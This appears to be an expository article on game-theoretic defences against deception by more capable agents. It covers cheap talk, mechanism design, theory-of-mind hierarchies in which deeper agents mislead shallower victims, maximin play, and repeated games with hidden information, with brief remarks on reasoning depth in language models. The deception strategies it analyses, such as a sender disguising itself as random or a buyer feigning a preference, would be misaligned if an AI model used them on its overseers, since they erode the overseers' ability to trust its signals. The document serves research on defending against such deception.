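# Game-theoretic defences against deception by more capable agents

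## Deception, capability and deterrence in a game

Game theory studies situations in which each participant's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. The outcome may be one that nobody intended, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* (2006) notes. A large part of the field, including defences against deception, concerns agents who know something that others do not and who may misrepresent it. In these defences, a weaker party, the defender, arranges the game or chooses its own behaviour so that a more capable agent, the deceiver, gains nothing by causing a false belief. This can work even if the defender never finds out what the deceiver knows.

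A game consists of players, the strategies available to each, and payoffs, which are numbers representing how much each player values each outcome. A strategy is a complete plan for every situation the player could face, and it may include random choices. A best response is a strategy that gives a player its highest expected payoff against particular strategies of the others. Strategies form an equilibrium when each is a best response to the rest, so that no player gains by changing its strategy alone. *Deceived while Rational* (Crawford, 2019) points out that equilibrium assumes both that players choose rationally given their beliefs and that their beliefs about one another are consistent. Crawford considers the assumption about beliefs far stronger. An agent's type is what it privately knows about itself, such as its preferences, information or abilities. A poker player's type, for example,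 includes her hand.

### What counts as deception

To deceive is to intentionally cause another agent to hold a false belief that one does not hold oneself. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, take this definition from philosophy and restate it in terms of behaviour. On their account, a signaller deceives a target about a proposition if the signaller intends to bring about the target's decision, the target believes the proposition although it is false, and the signaller does not believe it. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it knew the proposition was true and would have acted differently had it known the proposition was false. It intends an effect if the effect was its reason for acting, so that it would have done something else had the effect already been in place.

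The main example is a war game in which the signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the signaller knows which. A strong signaller prefers to defend and a weak one prefers to retreat. The signaller gets 1 for taking its preferred action and 2 for avoiding attack. The target wants to attack only if the signaller is weak. In one equilibrium, the signaller always defends and the target attacks only if it sees a retreat. A weak signaller then gets 2 by defending, compared with 1 by retreating and being attacked. The target does best not to attack a signaller that defends, because nine times in ten the signaller is strong. When the signaller is weak, the target acts as though it were strong, and the signaller defended in order to get that result. All three conditions for deception therefore hold, even though the target played a best response and the signaller made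 no verbal claim.

The definition excludes honest mistakes. A submarine that truthfully reports the position of a minefield over a noisy channel may unintentionally give the receiver a false position. A tennis umpire who wrongly calls a ball in misleads the player but believes the call is correct. Ward and colleagues concede that behaviour will not always reveal an agent's beliefs and intentions, and that all-or-nothing belief is coarser than degrees of belief.

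*Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2020) distinguishes lying from deception. A speaker lies if she says something she believes to be false, judged only by the accepted meaning of her words. Whether she deceives also depends on how the audience interprets her. If sellers inflate their claims and buyers discount them correctly, the sellers lie but deceive no one. A speaker can also deceive without lying, by choosing true statements that mislead.

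Silence is harder to classify. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* compares ordinary talk with games of verifiable disclosure, in which agents can withhold information but cannot lie. Sobel counts withholding as deceptive if another available message would have brought the audience closer to the truth. Ward and colleagues use a narrower test, under which silence is deceptive only if the speaker keeps quiet to influence a decision and the target ends up acting on a falsehood. Sobel defines persuasion as any message that makes the audience act differently from how it would have acted on its prior information. Persuasion is honest when it works by making the audience's beliefs more accurate. Ignoring everything the other side says always prevents deception, but it also prevents honest persuasion, which a good defence should allow.

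### A seller who knows more than the buyer

In a simple example market, a seller has many items, half good and half bad, and only the seller can tell which are which. A good item is worth 12 to the buyer and a bad one 2. The posted price is 10 for an item the seller calls good and 2 for one the seller calls bad. The seller values the items only for the money they bring in. If the buyer refuses an item at 10, the seller can still sell it to a dealer elsewhere for 2.

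If the buyer believes the descriptions, describing a bad item as good brings the seller 10 instead of 2. The buyer pays 10 for something worth 2 and so loses the 8 that the seller gains. The lie carries no risk, because a refused item still fetches 2, so the seller describes every bad item as good. The buyer can work this out. An item described as good is now worth (12 + 2)/2 = 7 on average, so a buyer who paid 10 would lose 3 on average, and nobody pays 10.

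By Ward and colleagues' definition, these lies deceive no one, since a buyer who refuses to pay 10 is not acting as though the item were good. Both sides are still worse off. If the seller described items honestly and the buyer believed the descriptions, the seller would take in 6 per item on average and the buyer would gain 2 on each good item. With talk alone, the seller gets 2 for every item and the buyer gains nothing. Sobel reports the same pattern in a standard class of games with cheap talk, meaning messages that cost nothing to send and bind no one. In these games, the possibility of lying also hurts the liar, who would do better on average facing a fully informed audience.

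Without the outside dealer, a refused item would fetch nothing, so a seller who lied about a bad item would risk losing the 2 that honesty would earn. In equilibrium, the seller would lie about only a quarter of the bad items, and four in five of the items it described as good would be good. Those items would be worth 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 2 = 10 on average, exactly the price, so the buyer would be indifferent between buying and refusing. The buyer would pay 10 a fifth of the time, so that a lie would earn 2 on average, the same as honesty. Some lies would therefore deceive the buyer.

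Real buyers are probably more gullible than either calculation assumes. Crawford discusses an experiment by Wang, Spezio and Camerer in which a sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and sent a message about it to a receiver, who then chose a number. The receiver wanted to match the true number, and the sender wanted the receiver to overshoot it by a fixed amount. When that amount is 2, the receiver ignores the message and chooses 3 in every equilibrium. In the experiment, senders exaggerated, but their messages still carried information, and receivers trusted the messages more than they should have. The result that nobody pays 10 therefore assumes that buyers reason their way to equilibrium, and an actual market would probably contain a few who pay 10 and regret it.

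### Mechanisms and the revelation principle

The posted prices are a simple mechanism, meaning a set of rules, fixed in advance, that turns reports or actions into outcomes and rewards. A mechanism is incentive compatible if honest reporting is an equilibrium under it, and the posted prices do not meet this condition. The economist Leonid Hurwicz introduced the term "incentive compatible". According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), his original definition was stricter, requiring honesty to be each agent's best choice whatever the others did.

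Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, gives an example in which changing the rules makes honesty an equilibrium. An object is worth either 0 or 80 to its owner and either 20 or 100 to a potential buyer, each with probability one half, and each side knows only its own value. A mediator asks both for their values and, if the buyer's is higher, recommends a price halfway between them. An owner who values the object at 0 and says so makes a profit of 10 half the time and 50 the other half, for an expected profit of 30. If he claims 80 instead, he sells only to a buyer who values it at 100, but the price is 90 and his expected profit rises to 45, so he lies.

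Myerson fixes this by changing the prices and letting some trades fail. When one side is eager to trade and the other reluctant, the mediator now recommends a trade with probability only 5/6, at a price that leaves the reluctant side no profit. The eager owner's expected profit is 33.33 whether or not he is honest, so he gains nothing by lying. But there is an overall 1/12 chance that the two fail to make a trade that would have helped both.

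The revelation principle makes such repairs a general method. For any equilibrium of any mechanism, there is an incentive-compatible mechanism in which agents simply report their types and the outcome is the same. Suppose that under the original rules an agent of type *t* does best by sending the message *m*(*t*), which may be a lie. A mediator can instead ask for the agent's type, work out the corresponding message and apply the old rules to it. Reporting a false type *t′* then has the same effect as sending *m*(*t′*) under the old rules, and *m*(*t*) was already the agent's best message, so the agent does best by reporting honestly.

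The revelation principle narrows the designer's search, because the designer can find the best achievable result by looking only at mechanisms in which honesty is an equilibrium. It does not improve the outcome itself. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cautions that the same mechanism may have other, worse equilibria, which the principle does not rule out.

A seller who cares only about payment will give whichever description brings more. If the buyer has only talk to go on, a given description brings the same expected payment whether the item is good or bad, so honesty is an equilibrium only if both descriptions bring the same amount. By the revelation principle, no other scheme based on talk alone can make good items earn more than bad ones. Myerson's mediator could use a difference between owners, because one who values the object at 0 loses more from a failed trade than one who values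 it at 80. Rasmusen's *Myerson Mechanism Design* (2005) describes a market halfway between these two cases, in which the seller values high-quality units at 40 and low-quality units at 20. A seller with low-quality units is therefore keener to sell, and a designer can exploit that.

All of this assumes that the designer can commit, which means binding oneself in advance to a strategy, possibly a random one, that the other side can learn. If the buyer promises to pay 7 for every item and asks for descriptions only for its own records, the seller has no reason to lie. The buyer then breaks even and learns which items are bad. But a buyer who can break the promise will want to pay only 2 once it hears that an item is bad. A seller who foresees this goes back to describing everything as good.

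Doval and Skreta (2018), in *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment*, give the same explanation for the general failure. An honest report reveals the agent's type, so the agent may prefer to misreport if the designer cannot commit to leave that information unused. Bester and Strausz (2001), in *Contracting with Imperfect Commitment and the Revelation Principle*, showed that with a single agent the designer can still use a mechanism under which truthful reporting is an optimal strategy, though the agent may not always report truthfully. Doval and Skreta restore truthful reporting for a designer that can commit only one period at a time, but only by letting the mechanism limit how much the designer learns from each report.

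### Removing the gain and punishing the lie

The flat price of 7 makes deception unprofitable by removing the deceiver's gain. A better-known example is the Clarke–Groves mechanism for deciding on a shared project such as a bridge. Each person reports what the bridge is worth to her, the group builds it if the reports add up to more than the cost, and each person then pays the cost minus the total that everyone else reported. If the bridge costs 100 and the others report 70, she pays 30 if she reports any value above 30. Her report decides only whether the group builds, and she wants it to build exactly when the bridge is worth more than 30 to her. So she does best to report truthfully, whatever the others do.

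Punishment leaves the gain from a lie in place but adds a larger loss. Sobel models the extreme case, in which the penalty *K* for a false claim is so large that no speaker ever makes one. In the seller's market, a penalty above 8 would be enough if every lie were punished, but a buyer who audits only some of the items needs a larger one.

Removing the gain from lying does not require anyone to catch a lie, but it can be expensive. A flat price gives a seller no reason to supply good items if they cost more to make, and the Clarke–Groves payments do not in general add up to the cost of the bridge. Punishment lets the buyer go on paying more for quality, but somebody has to establish that the claim was false. Evidence can help with this. The *Hotelling Lectures* (2023) observe that a designer can often punish an agent who claims to be of a certain type but fails to produce the evidence that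 this type would have. Both approaches usually depend on commitment, since a buyer may be tempted to break a generous promise or skip a costly punishment.

### Three ways of being more capable

The seller's only advantage over the buyer is hidden information. The buyer in the example reasons without error and still loses, and more thinking would not tell it which items are bad. Hidden abilities give the same kind of advantage. In the war game, the target cannot observe the signaller's strength, and an agent that can do more than it shows has a private type, just as a seller of unlabelled goods does. The defender needs a source of information other than the deceiver's claims, or rules under which the hidden fact no longer benefits the deceiver.

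An advantage in computation or memory is different because it can exist even when both sides have seen the same facts. A seller with records of ten thousand sales can look up which phrases worked on which buyers, while a buyer who remembers only the last purchase cannot notice the pattern. Likewise, a player who can search further ahead may find a profitable deviation that the defender missed, so a strategy that looks safe to the defender may not be.

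A deceiver can also model the defender more deeply than the defender models the deceiver. The depth of mentalising, written DoM(*k*), counts the layers of "I think that you think" that an agent can represent. Crawford cites an example from the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*. The defeated general Cao Cao must flee by an easy main road or by the awful Huarong Road. His pursuer Kongming waits in ambush on the Huarong Road and lights campfires there in plain view. Cao Cao thinks the fires are a trick to scare him off an empty road, so he goes that way and walks into the ambush. Kongming's signal was literally true, and both generals knew the roads. In Crawford's reading, Cao Cao reasoned two steps deep and Kongming three.

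## How an agent that models its victim profits from deceiving it

Kongming won because he could predict how Cao Cao would interpret the campfires. Researchers model this kind of advantage with a cognitive hierarchy, in which each agent above the lowest level assumes its opponents reason one level below it. The lowest, a DoM(-1) agent, has no model of other agents and reacts to their actions as part of the environment. A DoM(0) agent assumes its opponent is a DoM(-1) agent and infers the opponent's preferences from its actions. A DoM(1) agent assumes its opponent is a DoM(0) agent, so it also tracks what the opponent believes and how its own actions would change those beliefs.

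The formal version is the interactive partially observable Markov decision process, or interactive POMDP, from a 2005 paper by Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi. An ordinary POMDP describes an agent that cannot see the full state of the world and updates its beliefs from what it observes. In the interactive version, the agent is also unsure of its opponent's type. For a DoM(*k*) agent, that type consists of the preferences and beliefs of a DoM(*k*−1) agent, whose beliefs concern a DoM(*k*−2) agent, and so on down to the lowest level.

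An agent built this way cannot represent an opponent as deep as itself or deeper. If a DoM(0) receiver tried to consider whether it faces a DoM(1) sender, it would need its own current belief as an input to calculating that same belief, because the sender's next move depends on what the receiver believes. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) argues that this self-reference leaves shallow agents open to manipulation by deeper ones. Equilibrium analysis avoids the circularity by looking for beliefs that are mutually consistent. The limit therefore applies to agents that reason in a finite number of steps, which a weaker player need not do.

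*A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations* describes a similar gap. A listener who cannot represent the speaker's beliefs has to ignore whether the speaker believes her own statement, which is what distinguishes a lie from an honest claim.

### Passing as a random sender

Alon and colleagues simulate the advantage in a repeated ultimatum game. In each of 12 rounds, a sender receives 1 unit of money and offers the receiver a share of it, in tenths from 0 to 1. If the receiver accepts an offer *a*, it gets *a* and the sender keeps 1 − *a*. If the receiver refuses, both get nothing that round.

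The receiver is a DoM(0) agent and expects one of three simple senders. One makes random offers. The other two have thresholds of 0.1 and 0.5, the least they want to keep for themselves. A threshold sender starts low and raises its offer after each refusal, until the receiver accepts or the sender reaches its threshold. The receiver can therefore get better offers from a threshold sender by refusing the early ones. A random sender's next offer does not depend on the receiver's answer, so the receiver does best to accept whatever it offers. A DoM(1) sender can work this out, and it profits by passing as random.

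Bayes' rule shows how the disguise works. The agents choose by a softmax rule, under which the probability of an action with value *Q* is proportional to exp(*Q*/0.1), so better actions are more likely but worse ones remain possible. A threshold sender values an opening offer *a* at 1 − *a* minus its threshold, so raising the offer by 0.1 makes it about 2.7 times less likely. The threshold doesn't affect these probabilities because it lowers the value of every offer equally. A random sender makes each of the 11 possible offers with probability 1/11. If the receiver initially considers the three senders equally likely, its belief after the opening offer is as follows.

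| Opening offer | Probability from either threshold sender | Probability from the random sender | Receiver's belief that the sender is random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.632 | 0.091 | 7% |
| 0.1 | 0.233 | 0.091 | 16% |
| 0.3 | 0.031 | 0.091 | 59% |
| 0.5 | 0.004 | 0.091 | 91% |

A DoM(1) sender that opens with 0.5 gives up half the money in one round and makes the receiver 91% sure that it is random. Alon and colleagues describe a threshold sender as repeating an accepted offer until the game ends, so if the receiver accepts 0.5 and the sender then drops to 0.1, it can't be either threshold sender. Taken literally, this description makes the receiver 100% sure that the sender is random. Later offers cannot lower that belief, because under Bayes' rule a hypothesis with zero probability stays at zero, and a random sender is equally likely to make any offer. In the simulations, the receiver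 favoured the random explanation in all 12 rounds.

The sender still has a reason to offer more than 0, because the receiver's choices are also noisy. A receiver convinced that its answers do not matter refuses half of all offers of 0 but accepts about 88% of offers of 0.2.

How long the disguise lasts depends on what the receiver thinks the simple senders would do. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) uses nearly the same game, but its threshold senders offer less after an acceptance. A drop from 0.5 to 0.1 would then look like a threshold sender's behaviour. By the same arithmetic, three accepted offers of 0.1 in a row would cut the receiver's belief that the sender is random from 91% to about 32%. The deceiver could restore the disguise by raising its offer once after an acceptance, because a threshold sender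 under this rule never does that.

The receiver has evidence that something is wrong, because a truly random sender has less than a one in 100 million chance of making 11 offers in a row of 0.1 or less. But a random sender is equally likely to make any particular sequence of 11 offers, and Bayes' rule only compares the explanations on the receiver's list. The receiver would also have to check whether any of those explanations fits the offers, which is the idea behind Alon and colleagues' own defence, the ℵ-mechanism.

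On average, the DoM(1) sender kept 40% more than the receiver expected when the sender's threshold was 0.1, and 70% more when it was 0.5. The receiver's expectation was wrong, so these figures do not measure how much more the sender earned than it would have without the disguise. Conditions also favoured the sender, which knew how noisy the receiver's choices were, could simulate the receiver's beliefs exactly, and planned over the whole game.

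### Feigning a preference

A buyer can use the same approach on a seller who watches what it does. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) describes a buyer that first walks to either an apple or an orange and eats it. The seller sees the choice and knows the distances, but not how much the buyer likes each fruit. The seller then sets prices for a second apple and a second orange, and the buyer buys one. The two distances add up to 10, as do the buyer's two values and the seller's two prices.

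Suppose the apple is one step away and worth nothing to the buyer, while the orange is nine steps away and worth 10. A buyer that ignores the seller walks to the orange and gains 10 − 9 = 1. A DoM(0) seller infers that the orange is worth at least 9 to this buyer and charges just under 9 for the next one, so the buyer gains about 1 more. A DoM(1) buyer takes the unwanted apple and loses 1. The seller now knows only that the apple seems to be worth at least 1, and does best to charge about 5 for each fruit. The buyer gets its orange for 5 and finishes with a total of about 4, compared with 2 for the straightforward buyer. (These sums leave out the small amount of noise in the buyer's choices.)

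Both deceivers take a loss up front to create the false belief, so they need to be fairly confident about how the victim will react. *Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems* (Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues, 2019) treats a model of the target's mind as a precondition for deception. Its deceiver estimates its chance of success by multiplying the probability that the target will trust it by its confidence in its model of the target. If both are 0.8, the estimate is 0.64. A cautious deceiver, defined as one that requires at least 0.75, would stay honest, while a reckless one that accepts 0.25 would go ahead. A defender that is hard to predict can therefore deter some deceivers. But a deceiver that meets the same unchanging victim often enough can also learn by trial and error which actions work, without any model of why they work.

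### Misleading people in equilibrium

The victims in these simulations don't know that an opponent like theirs could exist. *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (Crawford, 2003) studies the case where some of the potential victims know exactly what kinds of deceiver exist. Its example is D-Day, when the Allies pretended they would invade at Calais but landed in Normandy.

*Outguessing and Deception in Novel Strategic Situations* gives a version of the game with exaggerated payoffs. The Allies get −1 if they attack where the Germans are defending. An undefended landing is worth 2 at Calais and 1 at Normandy. The Germans get the negative of the Allies' payoff. Without messages, the Allies attack Calais 40% of the time in equilibrium, the Germans defend it 60% of the time, and the Allies get 0.2 on average.

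Under standard equilibrium assumptions, adding a free message does not change the outcome. If the Germans could learn anything useful from the message, they would use it to do better, and every gain for them is a loss for the Allies. The Allies would therefore do better with a message that contained nothing useful, and the Germans would ignore it.

Crawford gets a different result by mixing two kinds of player. Level-*k* players begin with the literal meaning of the message and reason a few steps from there. The simplest receiver believes the message, and a sender one step up lies to that receiver. A receiver who expects the lie inverts the message. Sophisticated players know how common each kind is and choose their best response to the mixture.

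A level-*k* sender who thinks he knows how the receiver will read his message expects to win wherever he attacks, so he attacks Calais, where the prize is bigger. If most senders are like this, a sophisticated receiver should defend Calais, since with the payoffs above that is her best choice whenever more than 40% of the senders she might face will attack there. A sophisticated sender therefore chooses the message that gets the most common kind of level-*k* receiver to defend Calais, and attacks Normandy. He wins 1 against those receivers, and also against the sophisticated receivers who are defending Calais against level-*k* senders.

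In Crawford's account, the sophisticated receivers know that a few senders will beat them this way, and they accept the loss because defending Calais works against all the other senders. Only the level-*k* receivers are really fooled, because they get the sender's plan wrong. This equilibrium needs sophisticated players to be rare. When they are common on both sides, the outcome is the same as in the game without messages.

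### How much extra depth helps

A little depth of reasoning can protect a victim from bad bargains. Crawford describes a betting experiment by Brocas and co-authors with three equally likely states, A, B and C. Player 1 learns only whether the state is C, and player 2 learns only whether it is A. Each player earns 10 unless both bet. If both bet, player 1 gets 25 in state A, 5 in B and 20 in C, while player 2 gets 0, 30 and 5 respectively.

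When player 2 learns that the state is not A, betting seems to pay 17.5 on average. But player 2 would never bet in state A, where she gets 0. So when player 1 knows that the state is A or B, he can find a partner only in B, where he gets 5, and he should pass. Player 2 then has a willing partner only in C, where she gets 5, so she should pass as well. In equilibrium nobody bets, but about half the subjects in the experiment did, and those who reasoned two or three steps were less gullible than those who reasoned only one.

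The benefit of modelling another agent's reasoning more deeply seems to level off quickly. In *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?* (2013), De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij simulated four competitive games between agents with different orders of theory of mind, or layers of reasoning about other minds. They then turned to trading in *Agent-based models for higher-order theory of mind* (2014). First-order theory of mind helped agents make better trades, and second-order agents did better still, but returns diminished above the second order. De Weerd and colleagues found this consistent with the results in more abstract games.

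The fruit market has a similar limit. A DoM(2) seller knows that a DoM(1) buyer will take a very close fruit whether or not it likes it, so the seller ignores that choice and prices the two fruits equally. A DoM(3) buyer expects this scepticism and can manage only small tricks, mostly when the fruits are about equally far away. Alon and colleagues describe it as cornered. But the sceptical seller still doesn't learn which fruit the buyer prefers. It charges 5 for each, so a buyer who loves oranges still gets one cheaply.

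Deeper reasoning also takes more computation. An agent that considers |*M*| possible models of its opponent at each level has to solve |*M*|^*k* planning problems to reason at depth *k*. With three models, that means 9 problems at depth 2 and 243 at depth 5. People are thought to reason about 1.6 levels deep on average.

There is less evidence about language models. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) points out that in many standard games several levels of reasoning lead to the same action, so an observer cannot tell them apart. Its games give each level a distinct action and test four models to a depth of 10. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) hypothesises that depth rises with model size and that a model keeps the same level throughout a repeated game. A model that never changed its level would be easy to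 deceive, because a deceiver would only have to work out the level once. Both studies are about how deeply models reason, and neither tests whether deeper models deceive shallower ones.

Reasoning too deeply can also do harm. A strict DoM(*k*) agent always treats its opponent as a DoM(*k*−1) agent, even when the opponent is much simpler. Alon and colleagues give the example of a friend who fails to wave back in the street. She may not have seen you, but if you reason too deeply, you might decide that she ignored you, or even that she followed you there to upset you. Their DoM(2) receiver in the ultimatum game expects either a scheming DoM(1) sender or a random one, so it cannot recognise a simple threshold sender. In their simulations, agents that over-interpreted a sincere partner in this way lost money. This is partly because the hierarchy is strict. An agent that allowed for a mixture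 of simpler opponents could recognise more of them, but would need more computation.

Other work suggests that the pressure to model opponents more deeply might never stop. Sarkadi (2023), in *An Arms Race in Theory-of-Mind*, simulated evolving populations of deceivers and investigators and found a cycle in which investigators had to be one level deeper than deceivers to dominate them. Alon, in *Theory of Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games*, contrasts this with his own finding that extra depth can be self-defeating. Which pattern holds probably depends on whether the victim can do without the deceiver's signals. The fruit seller can, because once its prices no longer depend on which nearby fruit the buyer takes, even a much deeper buyer cannot change them by taking the unwanted one. A victim that has to act on the deceiver's signals may need to keep adding levels, unless it can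 fall back on maximin play, which guarantees it a minimum payoff whatever the opponent does.

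## Strategies that stay safe when the opponent knows them

The sceptical fruit seller who charges 5 for each fruit is already playing a maximin strategy. The buyer always buys one fruit, so the seller gets 5 whatever the buyer likes and however deeply it reasons. With any other pair of prices adding up to 10, one fruit costs less than 5, and the buyer may want that one. A player's maximin value is the most it can guarantee itself whatever the opponent does, which here is 5.

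In many games, a player can guarantee itself a higher average payoff by choosing at random. The D-Day game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one side gains the other loses. The Allies lose 1 if they attack the site the Germans are defending. If the Germans always defend the same site and the Allies know it, the Allies can attack the other, winning 1 at Normandy or 2 at Calais. In equilibrium, the Germans defend Calais 60% of the time and Normandy 40%. An attack on Calais then earns the Allies 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 2 = 0.2 on average, and an attack on Normandy earns 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2, so knowing these probabilities doesn't help the Allies choose where to attack.

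The Allies would gain nothing by finding the 60% figure in a captured document, because both attacks would still be worth 0.2. They would gain a lot by learning the draw, meaning which place the Germans are defending that day. They could then land at the other one and win 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4 on average. The defender can therefore publish the odds as long as it hides the draw. It also has to choose the right odds, because if the Germans defended Calais 70% of the time, an attack on Normandy would earn 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

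John von Neumann proved in 1928 that safe odds exist in every zero-sum game with two players and finitely many actions. Let *x* be the row player's probabilities, *y* the column player's, and *A* the table of payoffs to the row player. In the notation of MathWorld's *Minimax Theorem*, the result is:

max over *x* of (min over *y* of *x*ᵀ*Ay*) = min over *y* of (max over *x* of *x*ᵀ*Ay*) = *v*

In the left expression, the row player fixes its probabilities first and the column player responds. In the middle expression, the column player goes first. The two expressions are equal, so neither player gains by seeing the other's probabilities before choosing. The number *v*, called the value of the game, is 0.2 in the D-Day game. A DoM(5) opponent gets no more against the safe odds than a DoM(0) opponent does.

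In exchange for this safety, the defender gives up the chance to profit from the opponent's mistakes. Crawford's sophisticated Germans always defended Calais and won 1 against each sender who attacked there, but Germans playing the safe odds would lose 0.2 on average to the same senders.

### Playing against someone with a secret

In the 1960s, Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler extended this analysis to repeated games in which one player has hidden information. In one of their examples, a coin toss selects one of two payoff tables for every round, and only the deceiver sees which. In each round, the deceiver chooses Top or Bottom while the defender chooses Left or Right, and the defender pays the deceiver the amount in the table. The players see each other's actions, but the defender does not see the payments until the end.

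| Deceiver's action | Table A, Left | Table A, Right | Table B, Left | Table B, Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In a single round, the deceiver should play Top in table A and Bottom in table B. Either column makes the defender lose in one of the two tables, so the deceiver earns 1/2 on average. But the defender can infer the table from the deceiver's choice. From the second round on, the defender plays Right in table A and Left in table B and loses nothing. Over 100 rounds, the deceiver averages only 0.005 per round.

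The deceiver can instead ignore what it knows and play Top and Bottom equally often. The defender then learns nothing about the coin and loses 1/4 on average, whichever column it chooses. *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Renault, 2008) gives 1/4 as the deceiver's best long-run average. A player who had never seen the coin could get the same average, so knowing the coin gives the deceiver no long-run advantage.

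In a game of known length, the deceiver can do slightly better by waiting until the last round to use its secret, when the defender has no time left to react. With 100 rounds, this raises its average from 0.25 to 0.2525.

### The concavification theorem

Aumann and Maschler's general result covers any finite set of payoff tables. With two tables, let *p* be the probability the defender gives to table A, and let *u*(*p*) be the value of the game if the deceiver ignores its secret. In the example, *u*(*p*) = *p*(1 − *p*), which is 1/4 when *p* = 1/2.

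The deceiver can change the defender's belief by letting its actions depend on the true table. Under Bayes' rule, the possible new beliefs must average out to the old one. By the splitting lemma, the deceiver can produce any set of beliefs that meets this condition. It can then stop revealing anything and earn *u* at the resulting belief. Its best average payoff from such a plan is cav *u*(*p*), where cav *u*, the concavification of *u*, is the smallest concave function that is nowhere below *u*. Its graph looks like a string pulled tight over the graph of *u*.

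The value of the long repeated game is cav *u*(*p*), by the concavification theorem. The deceiver can guarantee itself that average payoff, and the defender can prevent it from getting more. In the example, *p*(1 − *p*) is already concave, so revealing information doesn't help the deceiver. Other tables give different results. The second game below comes from Tomala (2021), in *Bayesian games, Repeated Games, Information Design and Persuasion*, and the third is in both his slides and Renault's survey. A slash separates the Top row from the Bottom row, and the two tables are equally likely.

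| Table A | Table B | Ignore the secret | Reveal it fully | Best long-run average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 / 0, 0 | 0, 0 / 0, 1 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4, by ignoring it |
| 1, 1 / 0, 0 | 0, 0 / 1, 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1, by revealing it |
| 4, 0, 2 / 4, 0, −2 | 0, 4, −2 / 0, 4, 2 | 0 | 0 | 1, by revealing part of it |

In the third game, the deceiver picks one row at the start and plays it in every round. It picks Top with probability 3/4 in table A and 1/4 in table B. The defender assigns table A probability 3/4 after seeing Top and 1/4 after seeing Bottom. In both cases, it loses at least 1 on average whichever column it plays. The defender can't avoid this loss even if it knows the deceiver's whole plan, because the row is only partial evidence about which table is in use.

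The defender's protection takes time to build up. Renault derives a limit on how far the deceiver's average payoff over *T* rounds can exceed cav *u*(*p*). In the first example the limit is 1/√*T*, so the deceiver can average at most 0.35 over 100 rounds and 0.26 over 10,000. The limit exists because the deceiver profits from its secret only by acting differently in the two tables. Doing so moves the defender's belief, which can't keep moving by large amounts for ever.

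### A defence without a model of the deceiver

The defender could update its belief after every round and play the safe odds for that belief, but only if it knows how likely the deceiver was to take each action in each table. The receiver in the ultimatum game was fooled because it was wrong about how the sender might behave.

Renault describes another strategy, based on David Blackwell's theory of approachability, which needs no assumption about the deceiver's behaviour. Blackwell asked when a player can force a list of running averages towards a target, whatever the opponent does. In the example, the defender tracks two averages, one of what it would have paid so far if the table were A and one of what it would have paid if the table were B. It can calculate both because it sees all the actions. It aims to keep both at or below 1/4.

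Suppose that after 20 rounds the players have landed on Top and Left 8 times and on Bottom and Right 6 times. The average loss is then 0.4 in table A and 0.3 in table B, which is 0.15 and 0.05 above the target of 0.25. The defender weights each table by its share of the total excess, so A gets 3/4 and B gets 1/4. It then plays the safe odds for the weighted average of the two tables, which are Left with probability 1/4 and Right with probability 3/4. If the deceiver plays Top, the defender's expected loss is 1/4 in table A and zero in table B, for a weighted loss of 3/4 × 1/4 = 0.1875. If the deceiver plays Bottom, the weighted loss is also 0.1875, from 1/4 × 3/4. Both are below 0.25, so the averages tend to drift back towards the target.

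After *T* rounds, the defender's expected average payment is at most 1/4 + 2/√*T*, or 0.27 after 10,000 rounds. This bound holds whichever table is the true one and whatever strategy the deceiver uses. In this example, the defender doesn't even need to know that the coin was fair. It does need to see what the deceiver does and to have a list of tables that includes the true one. But the list only has to cover what might be at stake, whereas the ultimatum receiver needed a list of ways senders might behave.

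The guarantee is weaker in some related settings. *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information and Short-Run Players* (Waizmann, 2022) replaces the defender with a series of defenders who each play briefly. The theorem still holds if they see all past actions perfectly, but if they don't, the deceiver can sometimes get more. If both players have secrets, the most one player can guarantee itself may be less than the lowest payoff the other can hold it to. In an example by Mertens and Zamir that Renault reports, the first player can guarantee itself at most −1/4, while the second can hold it to 0 but no lower.

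A similar gap can appear with a single secret if the players care about something other than their long-run average payoff. Bar Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan (2025) study "tail-measurable" payoffs, which do not change if finitely many rounds are altered. The deceiver can still guarantee cav *u*(*p*), but the defender may no longer be able to prevent it from getting more.

### Committing to a random strategy

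In a zero-sum game, a defender that randomizes optimally is not harmed by announcing its probabilities. In other games, announcing them can help. A player's Stackelberg value is the payoff it gets by committing first to its best strategy, which may be random, against an opponent that then responds optimally.

In the war game from the first section, the signaller gets 1 for its preferred action and 2 for avoiding attack. Suppose the target gets 1 for a correct decision, which means attacking a weak signaller or leaving a strong one alone. In the equilibrium described earlier, both types of signaller defend and the target never attacks, so its decision is correct only for the 90% of signallers that are strong.

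Now suppose the target can commit to never attacking a signaller that defends and to attacking one that retreats 49% of the time. A weak signaller gets 2 by defending and 1 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.02 by retreating, so it retreats. A strong signaller still prefers to defend. The target now attacks 49% of weak signallers and no strong ones, which makes it right 94.9% of the time. If it committed to attacking every signaller that retreats, the weak ones would go back to defending, and if it committed to never attacking, it would catch none of them. Its Stackelberg value is 0.95, which it approaches as it raises the attack rate from 49% towards 50%.

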